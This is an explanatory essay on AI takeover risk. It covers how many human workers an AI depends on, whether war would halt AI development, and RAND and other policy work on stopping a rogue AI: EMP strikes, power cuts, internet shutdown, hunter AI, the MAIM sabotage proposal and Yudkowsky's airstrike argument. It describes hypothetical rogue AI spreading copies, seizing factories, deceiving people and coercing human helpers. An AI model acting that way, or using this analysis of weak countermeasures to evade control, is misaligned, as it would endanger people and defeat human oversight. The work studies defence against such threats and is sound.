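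A large gas-fired power station may need only a few dozen employees, and a solar farm hardly any from day to day. An American nuclear plant typically has 500 or more. Routine work at all three is mostly automatic, and people deal with what goes wrong. An AI without people would find that work the hardest to avoid.

Freitas and Zachary reported in 1981 that Fanuc, a Japanese company, was opening a factory where robots would make other robots with about 100 supervisors. Fanuc expected to need less than a tenth of the usual workforce, and it has since run some production for weeks without anyone on the floor. The factory has high automation but low closure, because it has always received bearings, magnets and chips from outside. If it were cut off, production would stop when its stock of these parts ran out.

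More general robots are still scarce. Epoch AI finds that the main obstacle to making many more humanoids is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Existing reducer factories would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times the current output. Epoch expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

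Binder expects robot production to climb from near zero to tens of millions within a few years once AI can do all human cognitive work, but he says the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist. At 500,000 robots a year, building ten million would take 20 years. Timothy B. Lee thinks keeping an AI supplied now takes tens of millions of people.

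## Expert forecasts of AI independence and of AI development after a war

An AI could outlast those workers only if robots could do their jobs. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when that could happen. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Lee has spent years reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra would expect AI to keep running if a plague killed everyone in 2040, but Lee would expect it to stop.

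### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In her view, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep going and growing for centuries. She guessed that many people who say artificial general intelligence has already arrived would find this crazy. In a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Lee thought her timeline unlikely.

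| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible arrival | Within 5 years | About 20 years away |
| Chance within 10 years | More than 50% | Under 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | More than 50% | Under 10% |
| Median forecast | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Chance that it never happens | No figure given | 10 to 20% |

Neither of them calculated these numbers from a model. Lee said it was hard to put a number on his view, and he relies mostly on what he has seen as a reporter. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still rare in most places, even though they needed no breakthrough in hardware. Lee expects humanoid robots to spread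 slowly too. He thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable machines.

Cotra relies more on incentives. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, because they could then produce more at lower cost. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. The industry faces little regulation and adopts new technology readily, and an AI company could take over a slow supplier's work itself. Her argument is more convincing for chip design than for mines, power grids and nuclear plants. A self-sufficient AI would have to run those too, and governments regulate them heavily.

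In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra divides the path to AI independence into stages according to what would happen to an industry's output if its human workers left. Today, output would fall to zero in every major industry. Farms have far more machinery than a thousand years ago, but none of it would plant and harvest a field by itself. She calls an industry "adequate" once machines alone could produce something, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when it would do better without people, as a chess program already does.

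Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within a year after that. The resulting AI systems would learn physical trades from far less data than today's systems need, so she thinks automating chip factories and power plants would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

If the stages come in that order, there would be a period when AI was better than people at research but still needed them to keep the electricity on. A catastrophe that killed the workforce during that period would stop that AI too. Cotra expects the period to be short, while Lee expects it to last decades.

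### What divides them

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming the software, as she does for the slow progress of self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes precise force. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move in many directions. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots lack the sensors to collect the data that software would need to learn human touch. Others reply that robots could manage with different sensors, as self-driving cars do when they add radar and lasers to their cameras.

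If Cotra is right about the software, a better model could make robots already in use much more capable almost overnight. If Lee is right, those gains would have to wait until somebody designed and mass-produced better hands. But Lee also suggests that people could redesign machines with bigger knobs, so that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks.

He is at least as worried about how often robots break. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. How long robots last affects how many an AI could have. If factories make a constant number each year, the number in service settles at

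robots in service = robots made per year × years each one lasts.

With 50,000 new robots a year, an AI could keep 500,000 in service if each lasted ten years, but fewer than 1,000 if each lasted a week. Repairs would raise the second figure but take up some of the robots' time.

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He says thousands of people in Taiwan each know some detail that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

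Her first reply depends on companies finishing the training before a catastrophe kills the engineers. Lee wasn't sure companies would have much reason to hurry, since replacing factory staff with AI would save wages but might not make chip production faster. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and Collier added that attempts to build factories in the United States have run short of trained people. They did not settle whether AI would help with that shortage by doing physical tasks or by supplying the missing expertise.

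Another disagreement concerns the small share of work that is hard to automate. Lee says that for most tasks, a company can already buy a simple robot that does 90% of the job more cheaply than a humanoid would, and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying over the box of parts. He expects companies to continue this way until machines do 95 to 99% of the work. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so even 1% of today's work would occupy 36 million people, although an AI would not need everything they make. Many of them would work in awkward places, climbing telephone poles or crawling under floors to connect cables.

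Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over this remaining work. She points to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because developers trained them on a very wide range of text. Robots could learn many physical tasks together in the same way, but enormous quantities of text already existed, while most recordings of physical work still have to be collected.

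All of this assumes that the AI needs robots. Cotra also considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI in a data centre would direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to do this, but thinks it might take decades. He compares robots to aircraft, which outperform birds in some respects, although engineers are nowhere near building something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Conventional manufacturing also has no equivalent to the way a cut finger heals by itself.

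### How many people an AI needs

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI population running takes tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map every step of AI production, work out what people and machines each do, and estimate how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs. She thinks tracking the number of people the AIs need as it falls would be more useful for policy than waiting for it to reach zero. Once it is down to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI could manage with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Lee doesn't expect the number to fall to thousands while robots still leave 1% of each task to people, because there are so many tasks in so many places.

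The number of workers an AI needs also affects which catastrophes it could survive. If it needed 20 million workers, and a war and famine killed 90% of people everywhere, about 2 million of those workers would be left. The AI would stop running unless someone could train and feed replacements from the other 800 million survivors. If it needed only 1,000 unskilled people, a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of humanity would still leave about 8 million to choose from. The AI would have to find and reach 1,000 of them and persuade them to help, but it would not need to wait for robots that can do all the work.

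This makes AI harder to stop by catastrophe well before it becomes self-sufficient. "Tens of millions" is a guess, though, and nobody has published the map that Cotra wants. The number also depends on how long the AI has to keep running. A few technicians might keep one data centre going for a year, but replacing its chips would involve most of the industries that Lee describes.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

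Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoid robots and what they can do. Cotra would like to see a graph of improvements in robot hands, and to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next few years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. Lee would also look at cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

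The number of humanoid robots has risen rapidly. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installed in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), while its rival Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. About 16,000 more followed in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the last quarter matches the third, manufacturers will have shipped about 54,000 in the year, more than three times Counterpoint's 2025 total.

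Full-year forecasts for 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 humanoid robots worldwide, which now looks about right. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Market Bulletin* (2026) projected that China alone would make more than 100,000. For that to be correct, manufacturers would have to deliver more robots in the last three months of the year than in the first nine, unless TrendForce is counting robots that others leave out or that factories have built but not shipped.

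In the debate, Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of adequate robots doubled every year. If production doubled annually from 50,000 in 2026 and no robot ever wore out, the total would pass 100 million, the lower end of Lee's range, in 2036. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts slower growth, to just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, compared with 800,000 under annual doubling. The supply of precision gearboxes could also prevent annual doubling, because Epoch AI puts the limit at about 500,000 humanoids a year in 2030 unless suppliers expand.

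That date fits Cotra's forecast well, but it matters only if the robots can do the work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. About 19% greeted or guided people, and 13% went into manufacturing. More recent growth has come mainly from service work. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that AGIBOT, the largest manufacturer, expected to have about 1,000 robots in one chain of Chinese theme parks by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were still mostly running trials.

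TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 robots for the same six months, with more than 70% in industrial and commercial use. The total is fairly close to the other count, but the two sources differ so much on what the robots are used for that they are unlikely to both be right unless they use different categories. "Commercial" could include robots that dance in shopping centres, which may explain some of the gap.

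There is less evidence of ability. TrendForce reports that a Xiaomi robot reached a 98% success rate at handling screws in a car factory. This is impressive for a general-purpose machine, but a robot that handled 1,000 screws in a shift would fail about 20 times, and someone would have to notice and fix each failure. Lee made a similar point when he recalled that Waymo's cars could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago. Going from 98% to 99.99% means making 200 times fewer mistakes. The screw test also covered only one task, in a factory with people around, so it is weak evidence about what robots could do by themselves in a damaged power station.

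Figures on robots' lifespan and repair would help most in judging Lee's argument, but shipment counts don't include them. Robots working in shops may soon provide some evidence. The Chinese company Galbot has moved its pharmacy robots from trials to daily operation, and IT之家 notes that running around the clock exposes faults that laboratory tests miss.

So far, the evidence supports Cotra on the pace of production but does not resolve Lee's doubts about hands and repairs. Data from 2027 will be a better test, because Counterpoint has forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car-making will account for 72% of new installations that year. If most new robots are still dancing, greeting visitors or collecting data by then, Lee's view that people will keep an essential role would look stronger. Even if each of the roughly 54,000 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 could fully replace a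 worker, together they would replace only about half a percent of ten million people.

### How often people make this argument in public

An AI's dependence on people rarely comes up in public debate about AI risk, at least on the Lex Fridman Podcast. *Why They Disagree*, which Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately read summaries of what each guest said about AI and listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two lists and produced a final version.

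The researchers had 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, of which 209 concerned existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something similarly final). They had two doctoral students check 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning. Both accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented.

Only one speaker argues that an AI couldn't cause human extinction if it still depended on human infrastructure to survive and reproduce, while 12 argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity. The one speaker expects that superintelligence will probably arrive before AI can do without that infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out while some people survived. The speaker finds this reassuring, but Cotra, whose stages include a similar gap between research and production, does not. Two speakers expect machines to outlast humans,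 but over cosmic timescales rather than in the next war.

These counts measure what came up in conversation with one host, so they don't show what experts believe or whether the argument is sound. A guest might find an AI's need for electricity too obvious to mention. The counts also depend on which chains the models grouped as the same argument, and a slightly different grouping could raise a count from one speaker to two or three.

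The study is more useful for understanding why people disagree. About two-thirds of the underlying disagreements over existential risk concerned forecasts or cause and effect, and only about a fifth concerned present facts. Cotra and Lee fit this pattern, since they largely agree about what robots can do today. Seeing another five years of robot production might therefore narrow their disagreement much more than learning more facts about 2026.

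### Whether a nuclear war would stop AI development

A war could delay more capable AI without killing any AI that already exists. Alexei Turchin thinks most nuclear wars would not cause even a delay. He argues that if the great powers fought but many developed countries survived, AI development would not slow much, and it might speed up because governments would see AI as a new weapon to protect themselves with. He thinks only a war aimed at chip factories, data centres, power supplies, research centres and the world economy might be effective at slowing it. He doesn't recommend such a war, because he puts the risk that it would cause human extinction close to the risk from AI itself.

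Turchin is probably right that chip factories matter more than existing computers. Suppose that computing power for leading models quadruples every year and that better methods triple what developers can do with it, so progress is twelvefold a year. A war that destroyed 90% of the chips but allowed growth to resume at the old rate would set developers back by

ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years,

or about 11 months. If the war instead spared every chip but ended production, only the methods would improve. Progress that would have taken five years would then take about 11. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, perhaps because researchers had fewer machines for experiments, it would take about 31.

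But a war might have this effect even if it weren't aimed at AI. Chip production depends on single suppliers in several countries, and the famine after a large war would reach countries that no missile had hit. In Turchin's argument, the surviving developed countries race to build a new weapon, but they would first need food, trade and Taiwanese or Korean factories. His argument fits a limited nuclear exchange better than a war that darkens the sky for a decade.

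Others expect a significant delay even from a non-nuclear war. The forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asks how a war over Taiwan, on top of those over Ukraine and Iran, would affect *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. One reader replied that an end to trade between China and the United States could badly damage AI development in both. If they also attacked each other's power grids with EMP weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, the reader thought it safe to assume a significant delay before either could build an AI capable of taking over, but did not say how long. Such a delay would require the grids or trade to stay down for a long time, and engineers disagree about how long an EMP would disable a grid.

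A war could also slow one country and help another. The post imagines China gaining Taiwan and using economic warfare to burst the American AI boom, while China's own AI industry becomes the world's leader by 2030 or earlier. Another reader worried that if the United States lost its supply of chips from Taiwan and the two countries ended up with similar computing power, no company would have a large enough lead to pause when its AI turned out to be unsafe. AI might then arrive later but be controlled by more dangerous developers.

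People have also questioned whether anyone can predict the effects. In an older online discussion, someone asked readers to imagine a war between India and Pakistan that killed a billion people through its effect on the climate, and to say whether it would make a good outcome from superintelligent AI more or less likely. One reader called the question pointless without an extremely detailed model of how such AI would arise, and said it wasn't even clear whether faster hardware progress makes a good outcome more or less likely.

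The same reader noticed that many people assumed a delay would make AI less likely. But a disaster big enough to cause a long delay would also change much else, and those changes would probably matter more than the delay. For example, another reader feared that frightened governments might take more risks and abandon safeguards. After a complete collapse, survivors might not be able to rebuild industry at all, because earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach.

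A war could still have an effect despite these objections. Someone who knew which factories had survived could reasonably estimate chip production over the next year or two. The value of any delay would depend on how people used the extra time, which would be hard to predict from information about factories.

Forecasters have put numbers on related questions. In 2024, nuclear specialists gave a median chance of about 5% that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while people with strong forecasting records gave about 1%. *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a forecast of 30% from 34 people. It covers how AI might affect nuclear war, but not how a nuclear war would affect AI. Even a direct question about that would be hard to learn from, because forecasters improve by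 finding out how often they were wrong about similar events, and no one has ever had to restart a chip industry after a nuclear war.

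## Policy studies and exercises on destroying an AI deliberately

A government that had lost control of an AI could choose targets to stop it, whereas a war fought for other reasons would stop AI only by accident. Since 2025, researchers at RAND have studied what such a government could do once the AI had spread around the world. Other writers want governments to act much earlier, while the AI is still in training at a site they can find.

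### A nuclear pulse as a last resort

Vermeer imagines a rogue AI, one that acts outside human control in ways nobody intended. Its copies are spreading worldwide, it threatens an imminent catastrophe, and it may be able to run without human maintainers. He asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global reach. He leaves out missile strikes on power plants and microwave weapons because they would be hard to use on that scale. The remaining options are an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a shutdown of the internet, and AI programs built to fight the rogue one.

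An EMP seems suited to a global target, but the strong part of each pulse covers little ground. An explosion less than 100 kilometres up can expose more than a million square kilometres, most of which receives less than half of the peak field. On Vermeer's estimate that each explosion strongly exposes only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea, the number needed is about

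area to cover ÷ 100,000 km².

| Area to cover at more than three-quarters of the peak field | Size | Explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | about 8 million km² | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million km² | about 150 |
| All the world's land | 150 million km² | about 1,500 |

The first two results are Vermeer's, and the last extends the same calculation. Simple division gives 80 explosions for the United States. If the zones of strong field were circles, they would have to overlap to leave no gaps, which would raise the number by at least 21%, to about 97. Fewer would be enough if planners accepted weaker fields or targeted only data centres. Vermeer assumes the United States has, or could get, enough weapons to hit all the data centres of one country.

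The explosions would have to be spaced out, because each one ionizes the upper atmosphere and would weaken the next pulse until the air recovered. Nobody knows how long that recovery takes, so the length of the whole attack is also unknown.

Vermeer thinks an EMP attack would be viable only if four conditions held:

- the pulse damaged or disrupted enough equipment on the ground;
- the United States had enough suitable weapons, and missiles to deliver them;
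- the attack did more harm to the AI's plans than to people's ability to survive and keep fighting it;
- no other nuclear power responded with a massive strike of its own.

Vermeer finds the damage highly uncertain, and large computing sites may be among the best shielded. The comparison of harms is just as doubtful. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, a government that had wrecked its own computers, telephones and power grid would have crippled its own defence. Other governments would also see American nuclear missiles launching without explanation. He writes that this would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and that even partner nations might retaliate.

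Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. More explosions would be more likely to damage the AI enough, but would also do more harm to people and give rivals more reason to retaliate. The United States could warn other governments and explain its purpose, but it would then lose the speed and independence that made an EMP attractive. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that a global attack could meet all four conditions.

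The case for an EMP also depends on whether the AI needs people to keep it running. If it does, people can stop it by less destructive means, such as cutting its power. A self-sufficient AI would be harder to stop that way, but it would also have the machines and industry to repair itself after a pulse, while people would have lost much of theirs.

### When the target is known

If investigators know which data centres an AI is using, Vermeer suggests cutting the power to those sites or their region. This would carry less risk of nuclear retaliation than an EMP and do less damage to everyone else, since an EMP aimed at the same site would expose hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges across a million square kilometres. Grid operators can disconnect a site with equipment they already control, and reconnect it if the investigators turn out to be wrong.

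A power cut would also leave the site in working order for investigators. The disks would still hold dormant copies of the AI, but staff could search for them, lock them away or wipe them. After an EMP, the copies would still be readable, but staff might have no working telephones or transport.

The authorities would have to stop the backup generators as well, or wait up to a few days for the fuel to run out. If a site had its own solar panels or power plant, someone able to turn it off would have to go there. The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Russia showed that attackers can also stop a site by force, but a government does not need to use force on its own territory.

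Being sure that investigators have found every site is harder. Suppose an AI runs at 50 sites, and investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Missing one small site might not matter if the aim is to slow the AI down, but it could matter a great deal if the aim is to get rid of it. Vermeer's global options are meant for cases where nobody has a complete list of sites.

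### Cutting connections and hunting copies

Shutting down the internet could contain the AI. Its copies would keep running, but they could no longer easily spread or coordinate. Vermeer concludes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, because the internet has many redundant connections and belongs to many organisations in different countries. Even a successful shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, so people would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise that search without the internet.

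The harm to people would be severe, because banks, public safety services, armed forces and the controls of much essential infrastructure rely on the internet. An AI that needs human workers would be harmed too, because the power stations and suppliers that support it use the same connections. A self-sufficient AI at a single site might lose little besides its contact with the outside world.

Vermeer also considers using AI against AI. One idea, which he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was using and take up its computing power. Another is a "hunter/killer AI", which would look for and delete copies of the rogue AI. Both ideas are speculative. The hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to defeat it, but more independence would make it harder for people to control. More computing power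 might make up for tighter controls, because the hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to seize machines where it could.

That advantage means the order of the countermeasures matters. An EMP that destroyed data centres would take away the hunter's computing power, and an internet shutdown could stop the hunter from reaching the copies it was meant to delete. Vermeer suggests deploying the hunter first, then limiting the internet, and using an EMP only as a last resort. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but doubts that all the options together would be enough.

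He concludes that governments should agree on plans before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one. With such plans, many countries could act at once on their own territory, so no country would have to attempt a global attack alone. This seems the paper's most useful result, since simultaneous local power cuts could reach many of the same machines as an EMP and do far less damage.

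### Whether an AI could finish what a catastrophe began

An attack that harmed both sides would be worth considering only if people could outlast the AI. Six months before his paper on countermeasures, Vermeer and two colleagues published a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

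The hypothesis held for nuclear war. Even an AI that could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would most likely leave some people alive, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. The team found that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A rough calculation using the cube-root rule for blast damage suggests that 12,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each would flatten most houses across about 200,000 square kilometres, less than 0.2% of the world's land. Most deaths would come from famine, but places where people could still grow or catch food would escape it.

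The team could not rule out extinction through engineered disease. They also judged that deliberate, extreme warming could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. Neither could happen by accident, and it was unclear what AI would contribute to the warming.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study found an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, a connection to key physical systems, the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail.

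An AI set on human extinction would need to be able to survive without people, because the last of them would be so hard to kill. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would have to keep hunting isolated communities after society had collapsed. By then, the team wrote, the infrastructure that AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

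AI Impacts' argument that an AI would doom itself by killing its operators can deter only an AI that wants to survive. RAND's point also applies to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, because an AI that depends on people would stop running before it had killed everyone. But the RAND study warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so people might still die out long after the AI had stopped.

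The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks, published a reply titled *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that an AI much more intelligent than the researchers would not have to choose from their three methods. Its main argument is that an AI would try to take control before killing large numbers of people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any timespan. A comment under the post adds that the AI might have billions of years.

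If this is right, an AI's dependence on humans would protect people only for a while. An AI in control could order people to keep the power stations running while it built machines to replace them. It could also prevent the local power cuts that Vermeer recommends, because the people who operate the grid would be working for it.

But the Rotterdam example also shows that control requires enforcement. The Netherlands surrendered to a country whose army was already on Dutch soil and could arrest anyone who disobeyed. A dependent AI would have to rely on human followers for this, perhaps for decades, and any of them might turn against it. One reader of the post asked for a concrete example of how an AI could do it, and complained that the reply changed the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. The complaint is fair, but control matters at least as much as extinction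 to anyone who wants to know whether people could still stop an AI.

### When officials do not know who attacked

RAND has also run a two-hour crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, each with 11 to 14 participants playing senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

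In the opening scene, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun seizing factories, for reasons nobody understands.

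During the first scene, players in every run argued about who had done it, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
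| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess about the attacker could rule out the right response. Players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the cyber defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating data centres is close to the local approach that Vermeer prefers.

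Players doubted that the government could carry out these measures. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, which infrastructure to unplug, or how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that owned the machines. Some suggested building physical off switches into such systems, since a compromised machine might ignore a command to stop. This suggestion raised worries about security and civil rights in two runs. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to organise anything.

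Once players in all four runs knew the attacker was an AI, they wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using EMP weapons. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance for such an emergency. This channel might help with Vermeer's condition about retaliation, because Chinese officials who had followed the crisis would be less likely to mistake an EMP attack for the start of a war.

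In two runs, players also disagreed about what the public should do. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

The exercise is better evidence about officials than about AI, because RAND wrote the scenario and the players could not test whether any of their measures would stop the agents. But the same difficulties came up in groups ranging from mostly junior analysts to a mix of senior officials and their staff. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far.

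### Attacking a project before it spreads

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if a government acted before the AI had spread. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on such early action. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

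"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would see a rival's bid to dominate the world with AI as a threat to its own survival and would sabotage the project. The state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Because every major power could do this to the others, none could expect to win a reckless race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to track advanced chips and protect model weights from theft. They suggest building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

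Sabotage has a better chance against a training run than against a finished model. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months, and the large power supply and cooling plant they need are hard to hide. The unfinished AI depends completely on people, and its weights may exist in only a few places, whereas copies of a released model may be stored on disks anywhere.

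Even a successful attack might cause only a delay. Developers save their progress regularly, and they can keep the saved files elsewhere. Suppose a state attacks halfway through a 90-day training run and destroys 80% of the developer's accelerators, but a recent file survives. The remaining 45 days of work would take

45 ÷ 0.2 = 225 days

on the accelerators that are left, a delay of 180 days. The developer could shorten it by buying or borrowing more chips. The attacker would then have to strike again, against an opponent that expected it and had perhaps spread its machines among more sites or moved them underground.

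Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. Soon after the proposal appeared, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned its comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates only after being attacked, whereas MAIM requires it to attack a country that has so far only trained a model. This is closer to bombing a suspected nuclear weapons plant, and the country attacked may well retaliate.

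Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that rivals would know enough about each other's projects to act in time. A new training method could give a country a decisive lead without any visible change in its data centres. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that it would also be hard to decide when to attack. States that wait until AI systems are improving themselves with little human help may have too little time left, but if they act earlier, they may go to war over a project that was never dangerous.

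Supporters reply that large AI projects have thousands of employees and are not hard for a major power to spy on. They add that the limits nuclear powers set for one another in the Cold War were often vague too. These points are reasonable, but nuclear deterrence rests on damage that everyone can foresee, while a state considering sabotage would have to guess what the rival's AI could do and how long the damage would delay the rival. MAIM therefore seems more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a plan they could rely on.

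*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States give priority to avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the AI race or restrict its pace. The country would also keep as many options open as possible for later leaders.

### Yudkowsky and the risk of nuclear war

Yudkowsky set out the best-known position on military action against AI in a March 2023 essay for *Time*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries that joined would track every advanced chip sold and be willing to launch an airstrike to destroy a forbidden data centre in a country outside the agreement. He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk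 of large training runs.

He did not propose attacking data centres with nuclear weapons, though some readers concluded that he wanted to. He later said that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He did accept the risk that a country might respond to a conventional strike with nuclear weapons. He hoped that a clear agreement would make strikes unnecessary, because governments would know in advance what would happen if they broke it.

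His position follows from how likely he thinks it is that advanced AI would kill everyone. Suppose an AI project has a chance p of killing everyone, and an airstrike has a chance e of preventing this permanently. The strike also has a chance q of starting a nuclear war that kills a fraction f of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the strike saves lives on average if

e × p > q × f.

In the worst nuclear winter scenario, about 84% of people die directly or are left without food. If the strike has a 10% chance of starting such a war, the right-hand side is 8.4%. A strike certain to work would be worth the risk if p were above 8.4%. If the strike had only a 20% chance of ending the danger, because the owners would probably rebuild, p would have to be above 42%. Yudkowsky believes p is close to 100%, so he accepts the risk in both cases, while someone who puts it at 5% would refuse in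 both.

RAND's finding that people would probably survive a nuclear war gives some support to Yudkowsky's ranking of the two dangers, since humanity could recover from a war but not from extinction. But Vermeer, who led that study, rejects a general halt to AI development because people value its benefits. In his later paper, he warns that removing one existential threat to the government by causing another would do little good.

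Yudkowsky's airstrikes would also come earlier than Vermeer's EMP. They are meant to stop an AI from ever existing, when there is one large building to hit. The EMP is meant for an AI that already exists and has spread so widely that nobody can list the buildings it runs in.

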